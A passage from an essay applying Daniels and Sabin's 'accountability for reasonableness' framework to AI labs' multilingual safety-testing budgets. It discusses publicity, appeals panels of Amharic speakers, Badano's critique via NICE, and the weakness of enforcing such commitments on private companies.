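*Accountability for reasonableness* (Daniels and Sabin, 2008) sets four conditions for a fair process. Decision-makers must publish the grounds for their decisions and rely on reasons that the people affected can accept as relevant. They must be willing to revise a decision when new evidence or arguments appear, and someone must enforce these three conditions. However, no procedure can make a discriminatory decision fair.

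For a lab, publicity would mean much more than listing the languages in its tests. It would have to publish:

- the groups it considered, including those it decided not to test
- its estimates of each group's size, failure rate, over-refusal rate and severity, with margins of error and a note of who made them
- the hours or share of the budget that each group received
- the rule it used, with any minimum or value of ρ, and the results it expected from the alternatives it rejected
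- how people can appeal, what earlier appeals changed and when the next review is due

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* would add the gap between the best- and worst-served language varieties, measured separately for missed harms and for wrongly blocked content. It would compare each gap with the one expected if every variety were equally well served, because among fifty languages some will look much worse than others by chance.

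To avoid helping attackers, a lab could give detailed failure rates for weapons and hacking only to a regulator, in confidence. It would also need to explain its budget to the people affected. *What do District Health Planners in Tanzania think about improving priority setting* describes publicity as a duty to "push" the message out to all segments of the public. A lab would not meet that standard if it explained its budget for Amharic only on page 200 of an English system card.

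The alternative is what the philosopher Leonard Fleck calls "invisible rationing", a term that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses in its review of his book *Just Caring*. A lab that never tests in Amharic has limited how well it protects Amharic speakers, even if nobody at the company remembers deciding to.

An appeals process would need people who can use it. Citing a study of two Canadian committees that decided on new treatments, Daniels noted that the single lay member on the cardiac committee was less effective than the three on the cancer committee. A lab might need several Amharic speakers on its panel, some from outside the company, with access to the figures and a right to a written answer. They could use an appeal to show, for example, that the lab had rated a local insult as minor when people in Ethiopia understood it as a threat.

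Badano thinks the procedure allows too many considerations. Almost anything is relevant to getting value for money, so officials end up with long lists of criteria and no rule for weighing them. They then rely on intuition, which can hide the influence of habit or commercial interests. Badano's example is Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the public health service on which treatments to fund. NICE considers cost-effectiveness first. If a treatment scores poorly, NICE can also consider factors such as the severity of the disease, disadvantaged groups and the interests of children, but it has no fixed formula for combining them.

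A lab could partly answer this criticism by publishing its numbers. If it announced that it had chosen ρ = 2 and expected this to leave 52,200 instead of 44,400, outsiders could see what it was giving up and for whom. They could also notice if ρ changed in a year when the largest market complained. Publishing the numbers would not show that 2 was the right choice, and the lab could still adjust its severity estimates until the formula gave the answer it wanted, which is a reason to have people outside the lab score severity.

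Enforcement is the hardest condition for a lab to meet. Public health systems answer to governments and voters. Private insurers do not answer to voters in the same way, and *Limits to Health Care* (Daniels, 1997) treats their legitimacy as a separate problem. AI companies are in a similar position, except that many of the people affected live in countries where the company has no office and the local regulator has little power over it. A lab could appoint an outside body and commit to following its rulings, but it could also dissolve that body if the rulings became expensive. Unless a law or contract guaranteed it, an Amharic speaker's right of appeal would last only as long as the company chose to honour it.
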